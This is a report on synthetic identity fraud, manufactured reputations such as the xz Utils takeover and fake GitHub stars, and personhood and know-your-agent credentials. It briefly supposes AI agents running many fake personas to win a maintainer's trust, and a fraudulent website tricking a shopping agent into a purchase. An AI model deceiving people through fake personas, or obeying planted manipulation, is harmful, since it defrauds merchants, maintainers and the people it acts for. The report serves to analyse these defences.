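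Private estimates are far higher. The Federal Reserve (2020) cites the consulting firm Auriemma Group's estimate of $6 billion in losses in 2016, or 20 percent of all credit losses. The Federal Reserve's *Unmasking a Synthetic Identity Fraud Mitigation Toolkit* repeats an outside estimate of $20 billion for 2020. The Boston Fed cites $35 billion for 2023 from FiVerity, an anti-fraud company. None of these figures is the Federal Reserve's own measurement, though a Federal Reserve web address can make them look like official statistics.

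| Estimate | Amount | Year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN | $182 million | 2021 | Activity that institutions reported as synthetic, including failed attempts |
| Mitek and Datos Insights | $2.94 billion | 2025 | Unsecured credit |
| Auriemma Group | $6 billion | 2016 | Lenders' losses |
| Outside estimate quoted by the Federal Reserve | $20 billion | 2020 | Banks and other financial institutions |
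| FiVerity | $35 billion | 2023 | Synthetic identity fraud in general |

Part of the gap comes from coverage, since criminals also use synthetic identities to get car loans, open deposit accounts and claim government benefits. Part comes from definitions, because some lenders count any customer with a false detail as synthetic, while others count only wholly invented people. The largest part may come from guesses about how many bad debts are undetected fraud. American banks wrote off about 3.5 percent of roughly $1 trillion in card loans in 2023, or about $35 billion. FiVerity's figure therefore either covers much more than credit cards or is too high.

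Forecasts from sellers have a mixed record. Biometric Update's *Synthetic identity fraud to hit $5B in two years* (2022) reports that Socure, which sells identity checks, predicted American losses would double to $5 billion by 2024. Mitek's figure for 2025 is well below that, although Socure may have counted more kinds of account.

### Fewer invented people, more real ones

The best data on attempts come from SentiLink, which screens applications for lenders, banks and phone companies. SentiLink (2025) reported that the share of applications using synthetic identities fell from 1 percent to 0.75 percent during the second half of 2024. SentiLink's *What Happened to Identity Fraud Rates in 2H 2025* puts the average at 0.58 percent a year later, and its *What 170M Applications Tell Us About Fraud in 2026* (2026) reports a further decline in the first half of 2026. SentiLink sells identity checks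 and gains nothing by reporting that the threat has shrunk, so this decline deserves more weight than a rise would.

A serious objection is that SentiLink's rate would also fall if AI made some synthetic identities undetectable, because SentiLink would count them as honest applicants. Lenders would then see more new customers default and disappear, but they might mistake this for ordinary bad debt. Other firms also see a different trend. Insurance Journal's *LexisNexis* (2026) reports that the data company LexisNexis found a significant rise in synthetic identity fraud in 2025.

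British figures agree with SentiLink. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) reports that Cifas members filed 35 percent fewer "false identity" cases in the first half of 2026 than a year before, while impersonation using the victim's real address rose 12 percent. Cases in which criminals took over somebody's phone number, which lets them intercept security codes, rose fivefold.

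Criminals seem to be moving from invented identities to real ones. SentiLink found identity theft in 5.61 percent of applications in late 2025, nearly ten times the rate of synthetic identity fraud. Cifas also recorded a 69 percent increase in cases linked to money mules, although a new reporting category explains some of it. Mules let criminals use their accounts to move money, and they can pass every identity check because their documents, face and credit history are genuine.

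The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body UK Finance, gives both the value of the fraud that British banks stop and the value they lose, which is enough to calculate a success rate directly. The table covers unauthorized fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment without the customer's consent.

| Year | Value attempted | Value lost | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £2.40 billion | £784 million | 33% |
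| 2021 | £2.10 billion | £730 million | 35% |
| 2022 | £1.90 billion | £727 million | 38% |
| 2023 | £1.96 billion | £709 million | 36% |
| 2024 | £2.25 billion | £744 million | 33% |
| 2025 | £2.38 billion | £703 million | 30% |

From 2022 to 2025, fraud attempts rose 26 percent while losses fell 3 percent, the pattern expected if checks adapt. But most of this fraud involves existing cards, so it is only indirect evidence about new accounts. The banks themselves also estimate the value of the fraud they prevent, and UK Finance represents them.

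A narrower category, in which a criminal opens a card account in someone else's name, is a closer test of identity checks. British losses of this kind rose from £15.1 million in 2020 to £31.8 million in 2023, then fell to £16.1 million in 2025. The number of successful cases rose from about 20,800 in 2023 to 24,400 in 2024, then fell to 21,100 in 2025. Banks therefore let in roughly as many impostors in 2025 as in 2023, but the average loss to each halved from about £1,530 to £760. Cases peaked at 28,000 in 2018, long before people could make convincing deepfakes at home.

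While banks improved, criminals had more success against the banks' customers. British losses from payments that customers were tricked into making rose 19 percent in 2025, to £576 million. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects consumers' complaints, received about as many fraud reports in 2024 as the year before. Losses still rose 25 percent, to $12.5 billion, because a larger share of the people reporting had lost money. Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025* gives the next year's total. Fraud is succeeding more often, but against people, who can't update their defenses the way a bank updates its software. The FTC figures are of little use for measuring synthetic identity fraud, which seldom leaves a victim who would complain.

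### How gatekeepers have responded

The most direct defense against a synthetic identity is to check with the government that the name, date of birth and Social Security number belong to the same person. American financial institutions can do this through the Social Security Administration's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service*. With the applicant's consent, a bank submits all three items. The service returns a yes or no, identifies any item that doesn't match, and indicates if the records show that the holder has died. Better AI-made documents don't help a fraudster pass this check, because the bank isn't relying on the document.

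This check was slow to take effect. Congress ordered the service in May 2018, a pilot began in June 2020, and other institutions could not join until February 2022. By late 2023 the agency had spent about $62 million and recovered only $25 million in fees, because fewer institutions had signed up than it expected. Some of the 16 industry participants GAO interviewed found the results hard to interpret. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that the agency then cut fees by about 25 percent and promised better explanations when details don't match.

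The price still favors large institutions. The smallest subscription costs $5,100 for up to 10,000 checks, or 51 cents each if all are used, while the largest costs about 3 cents per check. A small lender can instead buy checks through a larger service provider. The service can't catch a thief who has somebody's correct name, birth date and number, which may be one reason criminals prefer stolen identities.

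Banks rely more on tests for live faces to catch stolen identities. The software may ask the applicant to turn their head, look for signs of a mask or a screen, or check that the video came from a real camera. The camera check matters more now because attacks that feed false video straight into the checking software have risen by 40 percent, according to Entrust. Independent tests lag behind these attacks. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 82 programs for detecting fake faces, using physical fakes such as masks and photos, and found that accuracy varied widely with the kind of fake. To judge how well identity checks are holding up, we most need to know how often the best current deepfakes beat a bank's full set of checks, but banks have little reason to publish that figure.

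Monitoring an account after it opens gives the bank more chances to catch a fraudster, who may pass a face check once with a face that isn't their own but must then behave like an ordinary customer for months. AI agents complicate this defense, because a bank can no longer treat machine-like behavior as a warning sign once honest customers use software to shop. LexisNexis saw traffic from shopping agents grow rapidly in 2025, from a tiny base, with no sign of bad intent. Some companies propose a different remedy, credentials that prove an account belongs to one living human.

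### North Korean workers under false names

Employers check identities too, usually less strictly than banks. For years, North Korea has placed technical workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false names, and their wages help fund its government. In 2024, a United Nations panel reported an estimate that this work earned $250 million to $600 million a year.

Christina Chapman kept employers' laptops at her home in Arizona so that workers overseas appeared to be in the United States. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen American identities, deceived 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison. American prosecutors also charged 14 North Koreans in December 2024 over a scheme that employed at least 130 workers and earned at least $88 million in about six years. If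 the number of workers was steady, each brought in about $113,000 a year. That is close to a programmer's salary, so the workers probably earned much of the money by doing the jobs.

In 2024, KnowBe4, a security training company, reported that it had hired a software engineer who used a stolen identity and an AI-altered photo. The engineer had passed a background check and four video interviews. The company discovered the problem only after its security software flagged the new employee's laptop for loading malware.

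These cases look more like erosion than the bank data do. Amazon's chief security officer said in December 2025 that the company had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024, and that applications were rising 27 percent a quarter. The security firm CrowdStrike counted more than 320 companies that had hired such workers in the year to mid-2025, more than three times as many as the year before. But companies had also started looking for them, and the success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many applications North Koreans sent. AI also doesn't explain all of these cases. Chapman's scheme ran from 2020 to 2023, mostly before AI could convincingly fake a face in a live interview, and it succeeded because employers had moved hiring online without replacing the checks that meeting in person had provided.

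North Korea can train thousands of workers, support them while they look for jobs and protect them from foreign courts. A small group can't do any of this. It might still deceive one employer, since a single placement took little more than a stolen identity, a capable worker and a helper with a spare room. State support matters more for repeating the deception hundreds of times and getting the wages out of the country. Even with that support, the schemes depended on helpers like Chapman, whom American police could arrest.

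### What a small group would need from a false identity

Fraud statistics count cases and money, not the number of people responsible. The same $3 billion in losses could come from a few large criminal organizations or from thousands of pairs of people. Sellers of identity checks often describe fraud as an industry, which suggests large operations, but they don't publish figures on group size. The data therefore can't show whether AI has helped small groups more than large ones.

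Synthetic identity fraud is also an easier test than most ambitious groups would face. A fraudster needs a false identity to last only until the money arrives, while a group that wants to run a business needs its accounts to survive years of audits, tax returns and disputes. If a bank has a 30 percent chance each year of discovering a false identity, an account has a 70 percent chance of lasting one year but only 17 percent of lasting five. When the bank finds out, it can freeze the money, and the group has no honest way to demand it back.

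Most lawful groups don't need to invent identities, since their members already have ones that banks accept. An invented identity is mainly useful to people whom banks have refused, or who want to look like more people than they are. On the evidence so far, they would do better to recruit a real person, but that person may talk, steal the money or go to prison.

Defenses against synthetic identity fraud are the greater risk to honest groups. Suppose 0.58 percent of applications are synthetic, as SentiLink found, and a strict check catches 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 2 percent of the rest. Of 100,000 applications, it would flag 551 synthetic ones and 1,988 others, so nearly four in five flagged applications would not be synthetic. Many of those would come from people with short records, such as recent immigrants and the young. A two-person company formed last month has the same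 problem. Britain now checks the identities of company directors, which can prove that the founders exist, but the company still has a new address, a new phone number and no payment history, much like a synthetic identity.

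## Manufactured reputations and the institutions that rely on track records

A two-person company can prove that its founders exist without giving anyone a reason to trust them. Customers, employers and lenders usually look for that reason in a track record, such as past work, reviews or several years of accounts. A synthetic reputation is a false track record made of invented reviews, credentials, followers or past work. Some advertisements for Medvi's products, for example, featured doctors who don't exist. AI has made several kinds of record easy to fake, so some institutions now ask newcomers for evidence that is harder to get.

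### Why a track record works as a gate

A track record is useful evidence of honesty because honest people build one in the course of their work, while cheats have to spend years earning one or pay for a fake. Suppose 80 percent of the strangers who approach a lender are honest, and 60 percent of the honest ones have a good record. The strength of a good record as evidence then depends on what share of the cheats also have one.

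| Share of cheats with a good record | Chance that a stranger with a record is honest | Chance that a stranger without one is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99% | 62% |
| 20% | 92% | 67% |
| 60% | 80% | 80% |

A lender who wants to be 95 percent sure that a borrower is honest can rely on a good record only if very few cheats have one. If cheats have good records as often as honest people do, a good record contains no information about honesty, and lacking one no longer counts against anybody. Honest newcomers would benefit if the lender then accepted everyone, but a lender who still wants 95 percent certainty has to look for other evidence, which newcomers may not have.

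A track record also deters fraud because its owner could lose it. A $10,000 fraud isn't worth committing if it ruins a reputation that would take $50,000 worth of work to replace, but it becomes profitable if AI can produce a replacement for $500.

### Which records AI can fake

AI can cheaply produce most records made of text or code, including reviews, profiles and articles. An agent could also send a software project small, plausible improvements every week for years.

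A sign of effort can become less useful to employers once AI makes it easy to produce. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the marketplace Freelancer.com, which gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Before that, letters tailored to the job had helped employers pick out good applicants. Afterward, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 percent, and by more among experienced employers. Employers instead gave more weight to work histories, which beginners don't have.

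A list of published books is also weaker evidence of expertise than it used to be. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research showing that monthly book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that more than half of the titles released in 2025 contained AI-written text. The second figure is uncertain because AI-text detectors vary widely in accuracy.

Records that depend on other people are harder to fake. Audited accounts need an auditor, who can lose a licence for approving false ones. A history of deliveries needs goods and paying customers. Someone who vouches for a stranger risks their own reputation. A cheat can still bribe or deceive these people, but has to do so one at a time.

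### The xz Utils case

One impostor earned this kind of trust before AI agents could do much of the work of building it. XZ Utils is free file-compression software included in many versions of the Linux operating system. The programmer Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how somebody using the name Jia Tan gained control of it. Tan sent a harmless first change in October 2021 and went on to do useful work. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. Collin ran the project as an unpaid hobby and had little energy for it.

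By the end of 2022, Tan could change the code directly. In February 2024, Tan added a hidden way to break into computers that ran the code. Another developer, Andres Freund, discovered the backdoor about five weeks later, before the altered version had spread widely.

Most of Tan's record was real. The early improvements worked, so testing them would not have revealed what Tan intended. The scheme mainly required time. Tan took 14 months to gain control and attacked about 14 months later. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name, so the case does not prove that a small group could do the same.

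AI agents could make it easier to manufacture a reputation by running many personas at once. If each persona had a 2 percent chance of gaining a maintainer's trust, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred would succeed would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 percent. But personas that run on the same model might write alike and make the same mistakes, so catching one could expose the rest.

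### How common fake reputations are

Researchers have found fake popularity on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, by looking for coordinated behavior. Users can star a project, and programmers and investors often treat the number of stars as a sign of quality. Sellers offer stars in batches of 50 or 100. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that gave one star and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects at about the same time.

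Researchers found about 6 million suspected fake stars on GitHub. At the peak, in July 2024, 17 percent of the projects that received at least 50 stars that month had run a fake-star campaign. The detection method can flag innocent projects, but 90 percent of the projects it flagged for campaigns had already disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5 percent of a random sample.

Fake stars brought little lasting attention. A 1 percent increase in fake stars was followed by 0.07 percent more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the gain that followed the same increase in real stars. After two months, it was associated with slightly fewer real stars. Many of the projects apparently existed to spread malware, though, and 84 percent were active for less than ten days, so a brief boost may have been enough. These figures are poor evidence about AI, because giving a star takes only a click,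 which simple bots and paid people could already do.

Reviews are a better test because somebody has to write them. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) examines 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses. It compares the week before and the week after each of ten dates when OpenAI released a model or cut its prices. Verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed purchase or experience, did not change significantly. Unverified reviews became slightly more negative, and their share of one-star ratings rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to verified reviews. The change was driven by new models rather than lower prices.

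Lerman and colleagues suggest that businesses were using AI to attack their rivals. But Trustpilot removes about 6 percent of reviews as fake and may be better at catching fake self-praise than fake attacks on rivals, so the remaining reviews aren't enough to determine which was more common. The evidence that businesses used AI is also indirect. Lerman and colleagues did not identify individual AI-written reviews, and they expected AI to make reviews more alike but found no significant change. The effect was small, but the data end in 2024, when models were much weaker.

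Even a few false reviews can hurt a new business. Two one-star reviews lower the average of a business with ten five-star reviews from 5.0 to 4.3, but hardly affect one with a thousand.

### How gatekeepers have responded

Open-source projects publish their code and have traditionally let anyone propose changes, so easily produced AI work reached them early. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, 2026) found that the number of proposals maintainers flagged as low-quality AI work rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Contributors had disclosed their use of AI in only 14 percent of these cases. Some maintainers pointed to concrete faults, while others flagged code only because it looked AI-generated.

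In June 2026 Ladybird, a web browser still in development, stopped accepting code from outsiders. The Stack reports that the project had attracted more than 1,200 contributors. In *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, Kling (2026) explains that a substantial contribution used to require substantial effort, and that this effort was a reasonable sign of good faith, but that this no longer holds. In *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate*, Shigeoka (2026) lists four other projects that restricted outside contributions earlier in the year, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex.

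Some projects still admit newcomers, but more slowly. Godot (2026), which makes free software for building games, announced that anyone with three or fewer accepted contributions would need permission before proposing a new feature. *Vouch* (2026), a post on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, describes a tool that blocks people until an existing contributor vouches for them. According to *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*, the Ghostty project makes first-time contributors ask in their own words to be vouched for, and puts repeat offenders on a public list that other projects can consult.

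Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions to arXiv, the largest site for papers that journals have not yet reviewed, roughly doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. On October 1, arXiv capped each submitter at two new papers per month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose 4 percent that month to a record 42,152, compared with average growth of just under 3 percent a month over the previous two years. There is no sign yet that the cap has slowed submissions, although one month is a short test.

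A per-person cap can't stop growth that comes from more people submitting one paper each. A paper also counts only against the limit of the person who submits it, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. The size of a group therefore matters again. If AI lets five people write 50 papers a month, they can post only 10 of them on arXiv, while an institute with 500 researchers can post 1,000. Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the pace of published science depend on how much time volunteer moderators have.

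Since January 2026, arXiv has also required first-time submitters to have an established author's endorsement, where a university email address used to be enough. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) describes a one-year ban for authors who leave AI-invented references in their papers, and reports that experts doubt arXiv can enforce it at scale.

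Since October 2024, the FTC has banned fake reviews, including those written by AI, in the United States. Its rule also bans the sale and purchase of fake followers for commercial purposes, and penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation. This gives an established American company good reason not to buy reviews. It deters an anonymous seller abroad less, because the FTC would have to find the seller before it could impose a fine.

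### The cost to honest newcomers

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared contributions to 294 projects in 2025 with a forecast based on the previous two years. Projects accepted roughly two fifths of the contributions from people who contributed only once, 18 percent below the forecast of half. The acceptance rate for everyone else was only 3 percent below the forecast.

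One-time contributors sent only about 25 more proposals a week than forecast, across all 294 projects. For these newcomers, the increase is too small to support the title's comparison of AI contributions to an attack that overwhelms a website with traffic. Their acceptance rate probably fell because their proposals were worse, because maintainers had become more suspicious, or both. The forecast can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed in 2025.

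An honest beginner suffers in either case, because a maintainer who has just read ten useless proposals may not give the eleventh much time. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* acknowledges that restrictions can fall disproportionately on well-meaning first-time contributors. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher complains that arXiv refused to make an exception to its endorsement rule, even after the researcher disclosed a disability. This is one person's account, but people who work alongside established authors surely get endorsements more easily.

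Incumbents benefit because old records become more valuable. A company with reviews and accounts from 2015 has evidence that predates modern AI, and no new company can acquire that honestly. But a cheat may be able to buy an old account.

Institutions can also harm themselves by shutting out newcomers. Godot's new rules are meant to preserve the supply of future maintainers, who usually start as beginners. A project that stops recruiting may end up with one exhausted volunteer, the situation that let Tan gain control of XZ Utils.

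### Faster ways to prove oneself

New forms of verification could make it easier for honest newcomers to compete. On Trustpilot, verified reviews held steady while unverified ones became more negative, which suggests that linking reviews to purchases makes them harder to fake. If customers learned to check whether reviews were verified, a new shop with 30 verified reviews could be more credible than an old one with 300 unverified ones. A dishonest shop could still pay people to buy from it and praise it, but each review would cost it money.

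Gatekeepers can also examine the work instead of the person's history. Afroz and colleagues asked 229 people who work on open-source software what their projects were likely to do. Tighter automated tests were the most popular choice, at 73 percent, and 67 percent favored making contributors show that they understand their code. Only 39 percent favored relying on verified identity or endorsement. A capable stranger can pass a test on the first day but may need months to find a sponsor. Written explanations are a weak check, though, because the contributor's AI can write those too.

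A newcomer could also put down a deposit that it would lose if it cheated. In the earlier example, a deposit of $15,000 would make the $10,000 fraud unprofitable even if a fake record cost only $500. Deposits would let a group with money but no track record compete immediately, but they would exclude a group with neither.

Tests and verified purchases work best when faults appear quickly, as when a parcel fails to arrive or a program doesn't run. They are much less useful when harm can stay hidden, as with a security flaw in a browser or a borrower who plans to repay small loans and vanish with a large one. Tan would have passed most tests of competence for two years. In such cases, gatekeepers have good reason to keep asking for a long record or a sponsor, and to limit what a newcomer can do alone.

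## Proof of personhood and identification for AI agents

A newcomer can fake a good reputation by secretly posing as its own sponsors and satisfied customers. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. The accounts that backed Jia Tan in the XZ Utils case, for example, may all have belonged to one party. AI makes the attack easier, because one person can now run a thousand accounts that write and browse like different people.

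One defense is personhood credentials, which show that a unique living human is behind an account, ideally without revealing who. Know-your-agent checks apply to AI systems that act openly as AI, and tie each agent to a person or company responsible for what it does.

### Why somebody has to vouch for people

John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) asks whether the members of a computer network can tell, from messages alone, that two strangers are really different. The only direct proof is a task that one stranger could not do alone, so Douceur considers tests that use up computing power, storage or bandwidth. Since the weakest honest member must be able to pass, an attacker can present this many identities:

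identities = attacker's resources / weakest honest member's resources

Someone with 500 times the computing power of an old laptop can therefore pose as 500 people. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can reuse the same computer to pass it under any number of names.

Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't stop an attacker from creating many identities. If newcomers need ten vouchers, an attacker who controls ten accepted identities can use them to admit any number of invented ones. Even an attacker with one cheap computer can get many identities accepted if honest members test newcomers at different times. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker can show a different identity to each group of ten and have 100 identities accepted. A system that can tolerate a third of its identities being hostile could then tolerate only a third of one percent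 of its members being hostile.

A CAPTCHA, the puzzle in which website visitors pick out traffic lights, is a test of this sort that uses human attention as the scarce resource. People have roughly equal amounts of attention, but anyone can now buy AI that solves the puzzles.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely, but notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity. However, the members in Douceur's model never meet, whereas an authority can ask for evidence from the physical world.

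*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) compares three sources of evidence that an applicant is a real person who has not already enrolled. An issuer can rely on government documents, but about 850 million people have none. It can scan irises or fingerprints, which nearly everyone has, but then people must trust the scanner and whoever handles the data. Or it can ask trusted people to vouch for others. This shows fairly well that someone exists, but not that they have enrolled only once, because a person with separate circles of friends may get a credential through each. Vouching systems therefore often start with people already verified through documents, biometrics or a meeting in person.

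### How a personhood credential works

Suppose Ana wants a credential. She first enrolls by giving the issuer evidence that software cannot produce on its own. A government might ask for her passport. World, a company that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, would photograph her irises with a device called the Orb.

The issuer then checks that she hasn't enrolled before by comparing her passport number, or a code computed from her irises, with those on file. The issuer can record that a passport number has been used without recording which credential it issued for that number.

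Next, Ana's phone creates a matching pair of numbers, a public key and a private key. The issuer adds her public key to a list of valid ones. Her private key stays on the phone.

When Ana joins a website, her phone gives it a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A simple version proves that she knows her private key, x. Her public key is y = gˣ, in a kind of arithmetic where nobody can practically work back from y to x. The phone picks a random number r and sends t = gʳ. The website replies with a random number c, and the phone answers with s = r + c·x. The website then checks that

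gˢ = t × yᶜ

Someone who doesn't know x could pass only by guessing c in advance. x stays hidden from the website because the phone disguises it with a new r each time. A personhood credential needs a longer proof, which shows that Ana's private key matches some public key on the issuer's list without revealing which one.

The website still has to stop her from signing up twice. Her phone therefore also computes a number called a nullifier:

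nullifier = hash(private key, name of the website)

A hash scrambles its input in a way that nobody can practically reverse. Ana's second attempt to join produces the same nullifier, so the website can refuse it. Another website gets an unrelated nullifier, so the two can't tell from their records that they share a user.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each giving one credential per person, so that nobody depends on a single issuer. This leaves a little room for deception. If a website accepts four issuers and allows one account per credential, five people can open 20 accounts, but no more.

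### World ID and the regulators

World runs the largest system of this kind. Eightco (2026), which invests in World, reported in July that Orbs had verified more than 18 million people, about 0.2 percent of the world's population. More than 39 million had joined the network, and people had used World ID proofs more than 475 million times. According to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), people who haven't visited an Orb can use weaker proofs, such as a quick check with a phone.

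Employers can require an Orb scan more easily than public websites, which would turn away nearly everybody if they did. Companies have also been quicker than consumers to see a use for the scans. In April 2026, Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported that World had struggled to win over everyday users but was adding integrations with Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Okta and Shopify. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) describes how Zoom shows a blue badge beside verified people and how companies can reserve the check for sensitive calls. Financial firms adopting the system, including Bain Capital and VanEck, will keep Orbs in their offices to enroll staff.

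Several governments have tried to stop World from scanning irises. In November 2025, Thailand's data regulator banned it from collecting scans in exchange for cryptocurrency and ordered it to delete 1.2 million of them, according to The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025). heise's *Data protection violation* reports a shutdown order in Colombia, a cease-and-desist order in the Philippines, a temporary suspension in Indonesia and a ban in Brazil.

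The Bavarian Data Protection Authority (2025) ordered the foundation behind World to erase iris codes collected between July 2023 and December 2024, if it was still storing them to compare with new applicants. That comparison is the uniqueness check, so once an issuer erases Ana's code, she can enroll again and get a second credential. World now encrypts its records so that the company can't read them, as Nusca describes. This reduces the risk of a leak, but any issuer that promises one credential per person still has to keep some information about everyone who has enrolled.

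### Lending a credential to an AI

Even a perfect uniqueness check can't stop people from selling their credentials or verifying an account and letting an AI run it. Press reports in 2023 described resellers offering Chinese buyers World credentials registered by people in other countries, some for $30 or less. At $30 each, a thousand credentials would cost $30,000. World's payments for enrolling may add to the problem by attracting people who only want the credential for the money.

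Nullifiers limit the damage because each credential gives a buyer only one account per website. A website can also suspend that account and refuse the credential in future, but this deters Ana only if she might want to use the website herself.

Issuers can also make people prove regularly that they still hold their credentials, for example with a face scan on their phone. Someone renting a credential then has to pay its owner for each check. The table shows the yearly cost of renting 1,000 accounts at two invented prices.

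| Face check | Owner charges $2 per check | Owner charges 1 cent per check |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | $24,000 | $120 |
| Daily | $730,000 | $3,650 |

The lower price is conceivable. Adler and colleagues note that people solve CAPTCHAs for bots for a fraction of a cent, and they expect similar "authentication farms" to appear if websites don't limit how often a credential can be used. But a CAPTCHA farm can give all its puzzles to the same few workers, while a thousand face checks need a thousand different faces every day. A small group that wants to pass as a thousand people would therefore have to find and keep a thousand people, any of whom may quit or reveal the scheme.

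A daily ten-second check would take an honest user an hour a year, but the burden on some people would be much greater. A refugee whose passport has expired may be unable to renew a credential based on it, and older people may struggle with the technology. Frequent checks are also hard to do without learning more about the user, and a dishonest website could fake one to collect photographs of passports. An issuer that protects privacy by keeping no link between people and credentials has trouble replacing a stolen credential, because it doesn't know which one to cancel. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates as a partial solution, but then everyone has to return to the issuer more often.

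World also officially allows one form of ID lending. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes software that lets a verified person delegate a World ID to an AI agent. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* lists supported agents, including Claude Code and Codex. A website that accepts such agents can confirm that a human backs each one and limit how much each person's agents do, but it no longer learns whether a human is typing.

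### How a merchant checks an agent

Personhood credentials are designed not to identify their holders. If Ana's agent orders goods and never pays, the merchant can suspend her credential, but it needs her name to sue her. Know-your-agent schemes provide a way to get that name. They differ in detail, but a full check on an agent that buys packaging for a small shop would go as follows.

The company that runs the agent registers it with a payment network or publishes the agent's public key on the company's website. The shop's owner signs a mandate, which might allow the agent to spend up to $300 on cardboard boxes before Friday. When the agent places an order, it signs the request with its private key and includes the time and a number it never uses again, so a thief can't copy the request and send it again.

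The merchant checks the signature against the registered key and confirms that the owner signed the mandate, that the order is within the mandate's limits and that nobody has revoked the agent's permission. If every check passes, the merchant accepts the order and stores the signed records. These records help settle later disputes by showing whether the owner asked for the wrong boxes, the agent exceeded its authority or the merchant sent something else.

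None of this shows that the agent has good judgment. If a fraudulent website tricks an agent into buying worthless boxes, the agent will still sign the order correctly. But the spending limit caps the loss, and the owner or the network can revoke the agent's access afterward.

Companies and standards bodies are building different parts of this process. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an American government agency.

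| Scheme | What it shows or does | Who decides which agents qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Signed requests show that Visa has approved the agent and what the agent wants to do | Visa |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | A special card number ties a customer's card to one agent and to limits on its use | Mastercard, which registers agents |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | Signed mandates record what the customer asked for and agreed to buy | The companies that use the protocol |
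| IETF's Web Bot Auth project | A request comes from whoever holds the key published at a given web address | Each website |
| NIST's project on agent identity | Guidance on applying existing identity standards to agents | NIST issues no identities |
| World's AgentKit | A unique verified human stands behind the agent | World verifies the human, and each website decides what to allow |

Visa's protocol uses the same method of signing web requests as the IETF project. Visa built it with help from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites. Cloudflare can recognize signed agents for its customers, so a small merchant doesn't have to build the checks itself.

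There is more evidence of interest in these schemes than of their use. Google announced its protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 partner organizations. In December 2025, Visa reported that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases by agents, while its network processes more than 200 billion payments a year. Those purchases were early trials, so they are weak evidence of volumes in late 2026. NIST was still asking for comments on its plans in early 2026. SecurityBrief reports that Okta, which manages logins for businesses, plans a product that checks whether a human is behind an agent, but has not committed to delivering it.

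### Amazon against the shopping agents

Identification helps an agent only if the platform is willing to admit agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, accusing it of disguising the shopping agent in its Comet browser as an ordinary Chrome browser. A court temporarily barred the agent from Amazon in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned that order in August, as PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026) reports.

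Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the Ninth Circuit judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity's tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws. In their view, the user, not the tool, was accessing the site. They also said a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The ruling settled only whether to bar the agent while the lawsuit continues.

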